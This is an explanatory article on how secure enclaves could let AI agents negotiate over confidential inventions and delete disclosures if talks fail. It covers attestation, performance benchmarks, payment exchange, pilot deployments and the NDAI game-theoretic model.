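# Secure enclaves for private negotiation between AI agents, with deletion if the deal fails

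## What problem does private negotiation inside an enclave address?

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a computer where the hardware prevents even the machine's operator from reading or altering a running program. Companies use enclaves to process sensitive data on rented cloud servers. Since 2025 a small group of researchers has been working on another use, in which two AI agents show each other confidential information inside an enclave and bargain over it. An AI agent here is a program built around a large language model that reads documents, exchanges messages and accepts or refuses offers on someone's behalf. If the two agents agree, the people they represent receive the deal. If they don't, the program in the enclave deletes everything that either agent disclosed.

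This problem is older than computers. Suppose a chemist has invented a production process. She has no plant and could make only $2 million from it alone, while a manufacturer with plants and customers could make $10 million. Both gain from a sale at any price between those figures, and without a sale, $8 million of value is never created. But the manufacturer won't pay for a process he hasn't seen, because it may not work or his own engineers may have already tried and dropped it. Once he has read the chemist's notes, she has nothing left to sell him.

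### The disclosure paradox

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives the classic statement of the problem. A buyer does not know what information is worth to him until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Economists now call this the disclosure paradox. Arrow also explained that the owner cannot always avoid it by keeping the information and using it himself, because others may be better placed to exploit it. This is the gap between the chemist's two million and the manufacturer's ten.

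Arrow expected a buyer who cannot inspect information to base his offer on the average value of such information in the past. Suppose that of every ten processes strangers offer the manufacturer, one is worth $10 million to him and nine are worth nothing. Any blind offer above $1 million then loses him money on average. The chemist can earn $2 million from her process on her own, so she refuses $1 million and leaves, which lowers the average value of the processes still on offer. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how this continues, with owners of good information leaving and buyers lowering their bids until the market collapses and only worthless information is left in it.

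So she would have to show him the process. If he then runs it in his plant and pays nothing, that is expropriation, the use of disclosed information without paying for it. Hold-up can occur wherever one side has to commit something irrecoverable before the two sides have settled the terms. Suppose he mentions $6 million over lunch, and she relies on that figure and opens her notebook. If he then offers $300,000, she has no good reply, because he already has the one thing she could have withheld. A sensible chemist foresees both risks and keeps the notebook shut. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) summarizes the standoff as "I won't tell you until you pay" and "I won't pay until I know".

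In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) give the historical example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. By their account, Harrison revealed the clock to claim a very large official reward. Once the officials had seen the design, he could not take back what they had learned, and they kept changing the conditions for payment. He needed forty years and the personal intervention of King George III to get his money.

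The same paper traces the idea to Richard Nelson as well as to Arrow, citing Nelson's 1959 article on the economics of basic research. The two are often paired, though they fit together less closely than they seem to. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, described both articles as studies of market failure and recalled having argued early on that patents on basic scientific findings would be a bad thing. Arrow himself was ambivalent. Information costs little to pass on, so society benefits most from an existing discovery when everybody can use it for free, and the trouble owners have in charging for it is then an advantage. That trouble does its harm earlier, when people decide whether to invest in research at all. Private negotiation helps the chemist sell her knowledge, but whether that kind of knowledge should be for sale is a separate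 question.

It is hard to count how often the paradox stops a deal, because conversations that never happen leave no record. Stephenson and colleagues cite a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, in which Dushnitsky and Shaver found that many relationships with investors never form and offered the founders' fear of imitation as an explanation. This is some evidence that the paradox prevents deals, but it does not show how many of the missing deals would have been good ones.

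The ordinary remedy is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the manufacturer promises not to use or pass on what he sees. If he breaks that promise, the chemist must find out, prove it, and go to court. Arrow doubted that any law could fully protect information, because it is hard to distinguish one item of information from a similar-sounding one, and because employees carry what they know from firm to firm.

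### Why people cannot promise to forget, and software perhaps can

The chemist's problem would be solved if the manufacturer could forget her process after deciding not to buy it, but as Bottazzi and Park point out, nobody can erase part of a human memory according to how a negotiation turned out. Even an honest manufacturer who turns the process down goes back to a laboratory where his own people may be working on the same reaction, and he now knows which catalyst works. He will find it difficult to keep paying for experiments with the others, and even he may not be able to tell which of his later decisions owed something to her notes.

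Schlegel and Sun illustrate what is missing with a thought experiment about a pill that erases whichever memories the taker chooses, and that others can see him take. The pill makes the sale easy. The manufacturer deposits the price with an intermediary and reads the process. If he likes it, the chemist keeps the money; if he doesn't, he takes the pill and gets his deposit back. Others must be able to see him take it because the chemist needs to be confident, before she opens the notebook, that he will not keep both the deposit and the memory. Schlegel and Sun call this ability conditional recall. It lets a party commit to forgetting chosen information, so that none of his later decisions can depend on it.

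Game theorists have mostly assumed that players remember everything they have seen and done. This is a fair assumption about people, but it need not hold for software. A language model computes each reply from its parameters and the text it has been given, and doing so does not change the parameters. Anything an agent learns during a meeting is therefore stored in its working state, which consists of the transcript, any notes it has made and whatever the surrounding program holds in memory. If all of this is erased, the next run starts from the same state as the last one.

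Unlike people, software can also be copied. The manufacturer can start a fresh copy of his agent for a single meeting, tell it what he is looking for and how much it may spend, and let nothing else on his side read the process. He and the chemist are their agents' principals, the people or firms for whom the agents negotiate. Both principals stay outside, so if the talks fail, the manufacturer himself will not have seen the process. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the disclosure paradox as one reason for building agents that forget. It also gives the example of a medical system looking for blood donors, who may not want to hand over their health records to something that remembers them.

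The ease of copying is also a risk for the chemist. If the meeting takes place on the manufacturer's own server, his administrator can save the contents of its memory before deleting the agent, and the manufacturer can then truthfully say that the agent is gone. Schlegel and Sun see this as the main obstacle, because software can keep hidden copies unless some technology prevents it. Deletion protects the chemist only if nobody can take a copy first.

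### What an enclave protects

Enclaves are a candidate for that place. The technical literature usually calls them trusted execution environments, or TEEs. On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the operating system can inspect the memory of every program running on it. That party, together with all the software outside the enclave, is the host. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French government's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, describes how an enclave prevents the host from reading its data. The processor keeps the enclave's data encrypted in main memory, decrypts it only while the enclave's program is working on it, and encrypts the results before writing them back. The hardware holds the keys, and software outside the enclave cannot obtain them even with the highest privileges, so an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext.

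The standard definition in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry association, has three properties. Outsiders cannot view the data while the program is using it (confidentiality), cannot alter the data (data integrity), and cannot alter the program (code integrity). Outsiders include the system's administrators and the machine's owner. Integrity matters no less than confidentiality to someone with a secret to keep, because a host who could change the program while it runs could insert a line that prints the chemist's process.

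The enclave's protections help her only if she knows which program is running inside. Remotely, she can't tell an enclave running an honest negotiating program from an unprotected server displaying a friendly message. Remote attestation addresses this by giving her a signed statement that identifies the program and confirms that it is running in a genuine enclave.

1. The maker of the chip equips it with a secret key and signs a certificate for that key, so that anyone can recognise signatures from a genuine chip.
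2. When the host loads a program into the enclave, the hardware computes a measurement of it. This is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string that comes out different if anyone changes so much as a character of the program. The hardware puts the measurement into a report and signs the report with its key.
3. The chemist, or software acting for her, checks the signature against the maker's public certificate. She then compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the published negotiating program, which she or someone she trusts has read and built from its source code.

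If the two fingerprints match, she can send in her process. Until then, she sends nothing confidential. As ANSSI explains, the report can also carry a key for an encrypted connection, so that only the program she has just checked can read what she sends, not the host that relays it.

She no longer has to trust the manufacturer or whoever runs the server, but she does have to trust the company that made the chip, as NCSC, the Swiss government's cybersecurity centre, points out. Sources differ widely on how far that trust is justified. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", whereas ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from those they commit to resisting.

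An enclave also does not guarantee availability. The host can cut the power mid-negotiation, and the Confidential Computing Consortium lists such attacks as outside what the hardware addresses. The chemist may lose an afternoon, but her secret should stay safe. Attestation identifies the program but does not show that its code is correct, so a program with a bug that writes her process into a log file will still pass the check. The hardware also has no effect on the agents' judgment. If her agent accepts $2.1 million for a process worth $10 million, the enclave will carry out the sale.

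### The proposal and its conditions

Matt Stephenson, Andrew Miller, Xyn Sun, Bhargav Annem and Rohan Parikh combined these ideas in February 2025. Each principal gives an agent confidential information and instructions, and the two agents disclose and bargain inside an enclave. If both accept, the buyer receives the invention and the seller receives the payment. If either agent walks away, the program releases nothing and deletes the session. The name NDAI combines "NDA" and "AI", and Bottazzi and Park call this kind of enclave program an NDAI zone. The chemist no longer has to catch the manufacturer misusing her process after a failed deal, because he never receives it.

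That last clause holds only under three conditions. The program must release only what the principals agreed to, since even a note telling the manufacturer why the talks failed could reveal much of the process. The deletion must reach every copy of what the agents disclosed, including any saved state from which someone could restart the session. The hardware must withstand attacks by a host with a motive to break in. Stephenson and colleagues assume this in their main result but concede that real enclaves have vulnerabilities, and ANSSI judges the present technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack. With $10 million at stake, the chemist should at least object to a server on the manufacturer's premises.

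The remaining condition, which Stephenson and colleagues give in a footnote, is that the agents must be able to assess an invention well enough to bargain over it. For some inventions, that may require only careful reading or a calculation. Harrison's clock would have been harder to assess, because even if an agent had found nothing wrong with the drawings, the king would still have wanted to know whether the clock kept time on a rolling ship.

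## How does a negotiation inside an enclave run, and what has been built?

### One session from start to finish

Suppose the chemist and the manufacturer decide to negotiate in an enclave. Before either discloses anything, they agree on the program it will run. The program contains the rules of the negotiation and none of their secrets. The rules set how the agents exchange messages, how long they may talk, what counts as acceptance, and what may leave the enclave, to whom and when. The last of these is called the output rule. Both principals, or engineers they hire, read the source code closely, because they can't use attestation to check whether the rules are safe.

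Next, each side builds the program, which means turning the source code into the file that the machine loads. Two people who do this with ordinary tools often get slightly different files, because the tools add details such as dates and folder names, and even the smallest difference changes the measurement. A reproducible build leaves these details out, so everyone who starts from the same source gets an identical file. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure in detail, though for testing AI models and not for bargaining. It explains that without reproducible builds, a user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software but not which one. The chemist needn't build the program herself, because any honest auditor will get the same measurement, and a single auditor who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

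The comparison has to cover more than the negotiating program. Many enclaves today hold a complete virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a weakness in any layer could compromise the others. Trask and colleagues give the example of a remote-login service left switched on, which would let an administrator rewrite the code after the chemist has checked it. So the builders remove remote login, keyboard and screen, and each layer measures the next one before handing over control. The lowest layer is the chip's firmware, which is closed-source, so the chemist has to trust the chip maker. She can at least refuse a chip whose firmware is out of date. And since the maker ships the same firmware to every customer, the host can't give her a special version.

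Suppose the manufacturer starts the enclave on a suitable machine rented from a cloud company. This gives him one power the chemist lacks, the ability to switch it off. When the enclave starts, it generates a new pair of keys and puts the public key in its attestation report. The chemist can use that key to encrypt messages that only this enclave can read. She also sends a random number, called a nonce, and rejects any report that doesn't contain it. Otherwise the host could show her an old report from a trustworthy program that it has since replaced.

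Each principal checks the report separately, so neither has to take the other's word for the result. If the signature, nonce and measurement are all correct, they send their secrets to the enclave. The chemist sends her notes and her agent's instructions, including the lowest price it may accept, $2 million. The manufacturer sends his agent's instructions, some data about his plant, and a budget of, say, $7 million. All this has to arrive as data after the check, because if the manufacturer's budget were part of the program, the chemist would have to read it to rebuild the program and compare the measurements.

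The arrangement gets harder if he also wants to bring secret software, such as a reactor simulation that took his engineers years to write. The chemist would have to approve code she can't read, which might send her notes to his office. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions can calculate but can't send anything out, so the simulation could work on her process but would have no way to transmit it.

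Then the agents bargain. In the sequence that Stephenson and colleagues set out, the seller's agent reveals the invention, and the buyer's agent examines it and either makes an offer within its budget or leaves. The seller's agent then accepts or leaves in turn. If a time limit that the principals fixed in advance runs out, that counts as leaving as well. Suppose the agents settle on $6 million, which splits the $8 million gain from the sale evenly. In outline, the program does this:

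```
def ndai_zone(seller_agent, buyer_agent, budget, deadline):
    outcome = negotiate(seller_agent, buyer_agent, deadline)
    if outcome.both_accept and outcome.price <= budget:
        release(outcome.agreement)
    else:
        release("no deal")
    erase_session()
```

Bottazzi and Park give an even shorter version. The budget check here deliberately sits outside the language model. If the chemist's agent persuades the manufacturer's agent to offer $9 million, ordinary code compares the price with the cap and rejects the offer. After a failed deal, the program releases the same two words whatever the reason, although even a bare refusal can reveal something. Erasing the session takes more work than the one line suggests.

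The table applies Bottazzi and Park's comparison to the two principals. In the ordinary case, the agents' messages go into a log that both principals can read.

| | After a deal | After no deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Logged negotiation: chemist** | Every message, including the manufacturer's bids | Every message, including the manufacturer's bids |
| **Logged negotiation: manufacturer** | Every message, including the process | Every message, including the process |
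| **NDAI zone: chemist** | The agreed terms, and her payment | That there is no deal |
| **NDAI zone: manufacturer** | The agreed terms, and the process he has bought | That there is no deal |

### Where the language model runs

The `negotiate` step in the outline can expose private data, because many AI agents are small programs that send their text to a model on an AI company's servers. If the chemist's agent works this way, her notes leave the enclave with the first request, and typically with every later one, because the model needs to receive the whole conversation each time. The company may promise not to store or read them, and may well keep that promise, but she is using an enclave to avoid relying on such promises.

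This matters for *DealProof*, a software prototype in which two agents negotiate the sale of a dataset. Its developers say the negotiation runs entirely inside an enclave, but also say it uses Claude, a model whose internals Anthropic doesn't release. If the agents reach Claude through Anthropic's ordinary interface, the enclave protects the bookkeeping, but the conversation passes through outside servers.

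So the model has to run inside as well. The simplest way is to load a publicly downloadable model into the same enclave as the negotiating program. If the principals want a proprietary model, its owner will probably refuse to hand over the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), so it will have to run in a second enclave. The negotiating program must then check the second enclave's attestation before sending it anything, just as the chemist checked the first. The model's owner needs attestation too. Engineers at the software company Red Hat argue in *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* that attestation has to be mutual, and in their design the weights stay encrypted until they reach an enclave that has passed attestation.

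*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a prototype of the connection between a user and such a model. The two ends first agree on a shared key, and the enclave then shows that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip in protected mode. From then on, both ends encrypt and sign every message and add a nonce, so nobody in between can read, change or resend it. The group warns that nobody has audited the code, which it wrote only to measure delays.

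Both principals also need to know which model they are getting. A host could swap in a version trained to go easy on buyers and leave all the other software unchanged, so the attestation has to include a fingerprint of the weights. The cloud vendor Phala claims in *Agents IA privés* that its attestation covers the model's fingerprint, the agent's standing instructions and the list of tools the agent may use. For bargaining, the confidential part of the instructions would have to stay out of anything the other side can inspect. The tool list should be as public and as short as possible. An agent that can search the web could unintentionally reveal the chemist's catalyst by searching for its price.

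Large models normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), and until recently enclaves covered only the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protection. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain how the pieces fit together on a machine with an Intel processor:

1. The negotiating program runs in a virtual machine that the processor shields from the host.
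2. The GPU starts in a protected mode and sets up an encrypted session with that virtual machine. Data on its way between the two passes through memory that the host can read, but only as ciphertext.
3. If several GPUs share the work, they encrypt the traffic between themselves too.
4. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain of checks has succeeded.

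The chemist's software has to check both reports. A genuine processor enclave connected to an unprotected GPU would still produce a valid first report, and the host could then read her notes from the GPU.

The negotiation can also run without a GPU. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran language models on protected CPUs alone and concluded that this can be cheaper or more secure than using a protected GPU. This approach might suit a single negotiation that doesn't need to finish within a minute.

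### What the protection costs in speed

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than about 7% on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. People have usually quoted this figure, and Schlegel and Sun cite it as a reason to think the approach is practical. Some later measurements are better and others are worse. Chrapek and Copik found that protection reduced throughput on the H100 by 4 to 8%, and that the reduction shrank as inputs grew longer and the GPU handled more requests at once.

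Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's Anonym, found a larger penalty in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, which compared the same type of cloud machine with and without protection. The unprotected machine produced 17.7% more text per second with a model of 7 billion parameters and 21.1% more with one of 30 billion, so protection reduced throughput by about 15% and 17%. Protection also increased the wait for the first piece of the answer by 21.8% and 27.8%. They had switched off Secure Boot, which checks the software that loads when the machine starts, so a careful principal might not accept the configuration they tested.

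Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 chip and found a slowdown of 1 to 3% with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with the software as shipped. They work at a company called Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in the results. Calculation on the GPU is hardly slower. The delay arises in communication, because the processor has to encrypt every command it sends to the GPU, which raises the time per command from about 3.5 microseconds to nearly 16. In a simulated model that needed about 181 commands for each step of text generation, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling all the commands into one reduced this to 1.04 times. Benchmark results in this area therefore depend heavily on the test machine's software, and it isn't surprising that published figures differ by a factor of ten or more.

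*EnclaveX* (2026), which tested the H200, an H100 successor, again found the performance penalty highest for short inputs and few simultaneous requests. Two negotiating agents make very few simultaneous requests, but their inputs may be long if the chemist brings a thick notebook. Hazy Research measured an added delay of just under 1% with a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments).

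Even at the worst ratio in the simulation, a ten-minute conversation would take twenty-four minutes, which is not a serious obstacle for the chemist selling a $10 million process. Speed matters far more to a company that wants to serve millions of users this way. Asad and Grunseid didn't time the start-up or the attestation, and a one-off negotiation can't spread that time over many users, so the percentages are a less reliable guide to the overhead of a short session.

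### Exchanging the money for the process

Both agents have accepted $6 million. The enclave has to get the process to the manufacturer and the money to the chemist, but every message in or out passes through a machine that someone outside the enclave controls. If the manufacturer rented that machine and the process goes out first, he can switch the machine off before the payment order leaves it. The chemist can do the same before the process is sent if she rented the machine and the money goes first.

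The problem long predates enclaves. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties who can only send each other messages cannot toss a completely fair coin, because one of them can always gain some influence over the result by stopping early. Practical remedies therefore rely on an outside person or system.

The least ambitious remedy is to rely on the law to enforce the exchange. In Bottazzi and Park's version of the program, a successful session produces a binding agreement, and the principals can then deliver and pay as they would after any other sale. The chemist again risks not being paid, but this risk is smaller than the one she started with, because an unpaid bill for a fixed sum is much easier to prove in court than the misuse of an idea.

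She may prefer escrow, in which a bank or law firm holds the money until both sides have met their obligations. The enclave can encrypt the process, send the encrypted file to the manufacturer, and send the key to the bank. The bank then gives him the key and pays her. The bank can't read the process because it never has the file. But it could favor the manufacturer, who is probably the better customer, by giving him the key and delaying her payment on the pretext of investigating it. It could also make a mistake or go bankrupt. However, she knows where to find the bank, and it could lose its license if it cheated her.

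Stephenson and colleagues give the job to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed conditions. In their account it releases the invention and the payment together. Anyone can read a public blockchain, so the process itself can't go there, and the contract has to deal in keys. One workable arrangement looks like this:

1. Before the session, the manufacturer locks $7 million in the contract. If nothing happens within a week, he can take it back.
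2. After the agents have agreed, the enclave encrypts the process with a new key and sends him the locked file.
3. Once he has confirmed that he has the file, the enclave sends the chemist a signed payment order over her own encrypted channel. The order contains the price and the key to the file, encrypted so that only the manufacturer can read it.
4. The chemist posts the order to the blockchain. The contract checks the enclave's signature, pays her $6 million and returns $1 million to him. He reads the key from the published order and opens the file.

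If the buyer shuts down the enclave before the chemist has her payment order, he has a file he can't read and she has no money, so they are roughly where they began. Shutting it down afterwards makes no difference, because she can collect the payment without the enclave, and collecting it gives him the key to the file. The enclave also ensures that the file he opens is the one his agent examined, which a seller who delivers by post can't guarantee as easily.

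This still isn't perfectly fair, because the manufacturer can refuse to confirm that he has the file. The deal then collapses when he may already know that his agent agreed to buy. The contract also makes his deposit visible to everyone, including the chemist, who can see that he is prepared to pay up to $7 million. He can hide his limit by depositing much more than he means to spend, but that ties up the money for a week. *zk-Agreements* (2025) proposes keeping such terms private by having an enclave evaluate the agreement and publish only proofs or commitments, which are cryptographic statements that others can check without seeing the terms. Its security argument does not cover physical tampering with the hardware.

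Timing is also a risk, because new entries on a blockchain typically wait in a public queue before they take effect. If the chemist posts her order in the last minutes of the week, the manufacturer can read the key in the queue and try to get his refund through first. She should post early, and whoever writes the contract should leave a wide margin. The contract pays on the enclave's signature, so anyone who extracts the enclave's private signing key can sign a payment order and collect the deposit without supplying anything. If the contract contains a bug, there may be nobody with the authority to reverse the payment.

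Deposits can also penalize disrupting the talks. *The problem no one names*, one developer's account of a negotiation service of this type, has both sides put up a bond. Whoever cancels during the negotiation loses it, with half going to the other side and half to an insurance pool. This would make it expensive to cut off the talks out of spite, but it is hard to tell who cut them off. From outside, a manufacturer cutting the power looks much the same as a cable breaking at the cloud company or the chemist's connection failing. If the rule punishes the wrong party, an attacker can use it to make his opponent lose her bond. The rule must also let the agents walk away from a poor offer without a penalty, or the chemist's agent may accept a bad price to save the deposit.

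### What exists so far

Two organizations have used an enclave to test an AI model while keeping secrets from each other, though no money was at stake. A tester wants to hide the test questions because a developer who sees them might train on them, even by accident, and the developer wants to hide the model. This is similar to the chemist's situation, in which each side has a secret and the result depends on both.

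In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran an early trial with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2, which anyone can download, in place of a secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test. Each side first published a fake version of its asset so a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real one. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code, sent their assets into an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, and ran the code. The enclave delivered the result to the researcher and shut down, and the agreed software removed whatever state was left.

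Working out and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. The machines accounted for 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. For the chemist, this is probably a better guide to the effort involved than any GPU benchmark, though it may be optimistic because nobody in the trial had anything to lose. OpenMined later wrote, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the trial had missed the central milestone because neither organization had used the enclave to protect anything confidential.

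The later test that OpenMined was announcing involved real secrets. Google DeepMind put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave with one H100 GPU on Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, tested it with unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed these prompts before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts.

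The technical report by Trask and colleagues is more guarded. The plan was to restrict hidden code to an approved list of harmless functions, but Gemini depends on proprietary components that the engineers couldn't replace within the project. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code that handled its prompts, and it went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact build of the operating system, because the build takes private signing keys as an input. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. These gaps leave the evaluator more dependent on Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud. The test shows that two organizations will entrust real secrets to this arrangement. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement would have stopped Google from cheating if it had wanted to, though nobody has suggested that Google cheated.

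An evaluation also lacks the difficult parts of a negotiation. Nobody bargains or pays, and the program always releases a result. It never has to determine from a conversation between two agents whether to release or delete a secret.

The confidential inference that AI companies offer covers even less. A customer sends questions to a model in an enclave, and the machine's operator can't read them. The AI company Cohere documents a product of this kind in its *Confidential Computing Primer*. The model runs in a protected virtual machine, and Intel's attestation service confirms that the encryption key belongs to that machine before the customer sends any data. This could supply the protected model that a negotiation needs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, covers design principles and risks, and isn't evidence of a running service.

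Most products for agents have only been announced. NEAR AI has launched a system that runs agents in enclaves to protect their passwords and tools. Enterprise AI World reports in *OPAQUE Systems Secures Auditable Agentic AI Workflows* that OPAQUE offers similar protection to companies that let agents search their internal documents. These products address the problem of keeping a firm's data from its cloud provider, not of keeping two firms' data from each other. A patent text from Google, *System for a Secure, Outcome-Based Synthetic Labor Market Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), comes closer, though it is only a design. In it, agents work on a client's sensitive data inside enclaves and earn money only when the system has verified that the task is complete.

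Prototypes of the negotiation itself include DealProof and the service with the bonds, and the evidence for both is what their own developers have written. There is no known documented case in which two firms bargained over a real secret in an enclave and the program deleted it when they failed to agree. Such cases may exist, since firms seldom publicize failed deals.

Bottazzi and Park, who study NDAI zones, had earlier tried out the idea in a matchmaking app and the board game Diplomacy. In their 2026 experiments, they simulated the enclave by telling agents that they were in one and giving them invented attestation results. This was cheaper and faster than using a real enclave, and it let them read what the agents disclosed, which they needed to do to judge how the agents negotiated. Nobody outside a real NDAI zone can read those disclosures, and the researchers have not yet solved this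 problem.

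## Why would an inventor disclose everything to a buyer who can be made to forget?

The main argument that an inventor could sell her invention this way is mathematical. Stephenson and colleagues built a small model of an inventor and a buyer, worked out what the two would do without an enclave, and then added an enclave where their agents could meet.

### The model without an enclave

The seller in the model has an invention worth ω to the buyer. She knows ω, but he knows only that it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The unit is arbitrary. If 1 stands for $20 million, the chemist's process, which is worth $10 million to the manufacturer, has ω = 0.5. Without a deal, the seller can still exploit the invention herself and earn a fraction α₀ of its value. The chemist can make $2 million this way, so her α₀ is 0.2. A party's outside option is what it gets without a deal, which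 is $2 million for the chemist and zero for the manufacturer.

The inventor first decides how much to disclose. In the model, the invention is divisible, so she can reveal a part worth ω̂ and keep the rest secret. The buyer then either invests, by paying a price P for that part, or expropriates it.

| | Seller receives | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer invests** | P + α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ − P |
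| **Buyer expropriates** | α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ |
| **Seller discloses nothing** | α₀ω | 0 |

Whatever the price P, the buyer is better off by exactly P if he takes the invention without paying, and the seller can foresee this. If the chemist reveals half of her process, the manufacturer will use that half for free. The half she has left is worth only $1 million to her alone, so the disclosure costs her $1 million. Revealing a tenth would cost her $200,000. She therefore discloses nothing and makes $2 million on her own.

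### What the enclave changes

If both principals send agents into an enclave, her agent can show his the whole process before they settle the price. To predict that price, Stephenson and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, a rule for dividing gains that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. The rule selects the division that makes the product of the two parties' gains as large as possible, with each gain measured from that party's outside option. A sale creates (1 − α₀)ω of new value in total. If the seller gains g, the buyer gains the remainder, and the product is

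g × [(1 − α₀)ω − g]

Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each side gains (1 − α₀)ω/2. The price has to cover the seller's outside option as well as her gain:

P = α₀ω + (1 − α₀)ω/2 = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2

For the chemist, θ is 0.6 and the price is $6 million. She makes $4 million more than she would alone, and the manufacturer also gains $4 million because he is buying something worth $10 million to him.

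Theorem 1, the paper's main result, assumes that the agents faithfully pursue their principals' interests and that the invention is worth no more than the hardware can protect. Under these conditions, the only equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its own plan alone, is for the seller to disclose everything and the buyer to pay θω. Both are then strictly better off than without the enclave. The seller discloses everything because she earns more by selling each part of the invention than by keeping it back. For every dollar of value, the chemist gets 60 cents by disclosing it to the agents and 20 cents by exploiting it herself.

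Deletion makes this possible by changing what each side has if the talks fail. If the manufacturer reads the inventor's notes on paper, he can walk away with the full $10 million and leave her with nothing, so there is no gain left to bargain over. If the talks fail inside the enclave, what his agent learned is deleted, so he gets nothing and she still has her $2 million. The agents can therefore inspect everything and still bargain as if the manufacturer had seen nothing.

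With perfect agents, though, no deal fails, so the program never has to delete anything for that reason. As long as α₀ is below 1, every invention in the model is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so some price suits both, and perfect agents always find it. The chemist still has to believe that the program would delete what she disclosed if the deal failed, since otherwise she would keep the notebook shut. In practice, deals would fail for reasons that the model leaves out. For example, her process might suit a competitor's plant but be useless in the manufacturer's. This can't happen in the model, where an invention that is worthless to the buyer is also worthless to the seller.

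The gain depends heavily on the outside option. If the chemist could make $9 million alone, the price would be $9.5 million, and each side would gain only $500,000 and spend some of that on engineers and lawyers. At α₀ = 1, the price equals the full value of the invention, so neither side gains anything. The claim that both are strictly better off therefore holds only if α₀ is below 1, though the model's definitions allow α₀ = 1.

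### How much depends on the bargaining rule

The even split comes from the Nash rule, which the model assumes. Any price between $2 million and $10 million would leave both principals better off than no sale, so the manufacturer's agent might offer $2.1 million and refuse to discuss it further. In the paper's timeline, the chemist's agent checks whether the offer matches the agreed split and leaves if it doesn't. This protects her only if her agent would give up $100,000 to punish a bad offer. A program can commit to refusing more convincingly than a person can, but the manufacturer's agent is also a program and can commit to its low offer just as convincingly. The enclave makes the sale possible, but the division of the $8 million may depend on which principal gave the less flexible instructions.

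A buyer can be inflexible by setting a small budget. Suppose the manufacturer gives his agent only $3 million. If the chemist's agent accepts, she gets $1 million more than her outside option and he gains $7 million. Stephenson and colleagues discuss this tactic and suggest that the seller can respond by disclosing less. The chemist could sell half the process, worth $5 million to him, for the usual 60 percent of that, which is also $3 million, and keep the other half, worth $1 million to her. The manufacturer would then gain $2 million, instead of the $4 million he would have gained with an adequate budget.

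This answer works only if the process can be divided into parts. Half a recipe is often useless to everybody, and then the chemist has to take the $3 million or leave without a deal. This tactic is risky for the manufacturer, because he loses every seller whose outside option is worth more than $3 million. Stephenson and colleagues also suggest letting each side inspect the other's budget beforehand, so that the chemist would at least know what kind of negotiation she was entering.

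The model leaves little room for bluffing either. The seller can hold back part of her invention but can't make it look more valuable than it is, and both sides know α₀. A real chemist could bring a notebook full of made-up yields, or claim that another firm had offered her $5 million. If the manufacturer's agent believed the claim about the offer, the same formula would raise the price to $7.5 million. Deletion doesn't stop her from lying, and it may make lying more tempting, since nobody remembers what she claimed after a failed deal.

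### Can she sell the process without an enclave?

Theorem 1 compares the enclave with a situation in which the chemist has nothing left to bargain with once she has disclosed. Economists have found situations in which an inventor does better after disclosing. Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, studied an inventor who has little money and no legal rights to her invention, which is easy to copy. She can either negotiate a contract before she reveals anything, with payment depending on how the invention turns out, or reveal it first and then negotiate with a buyer who knows everything. They found that she can expect a sizable share of the invention's market value if she reveals it first.

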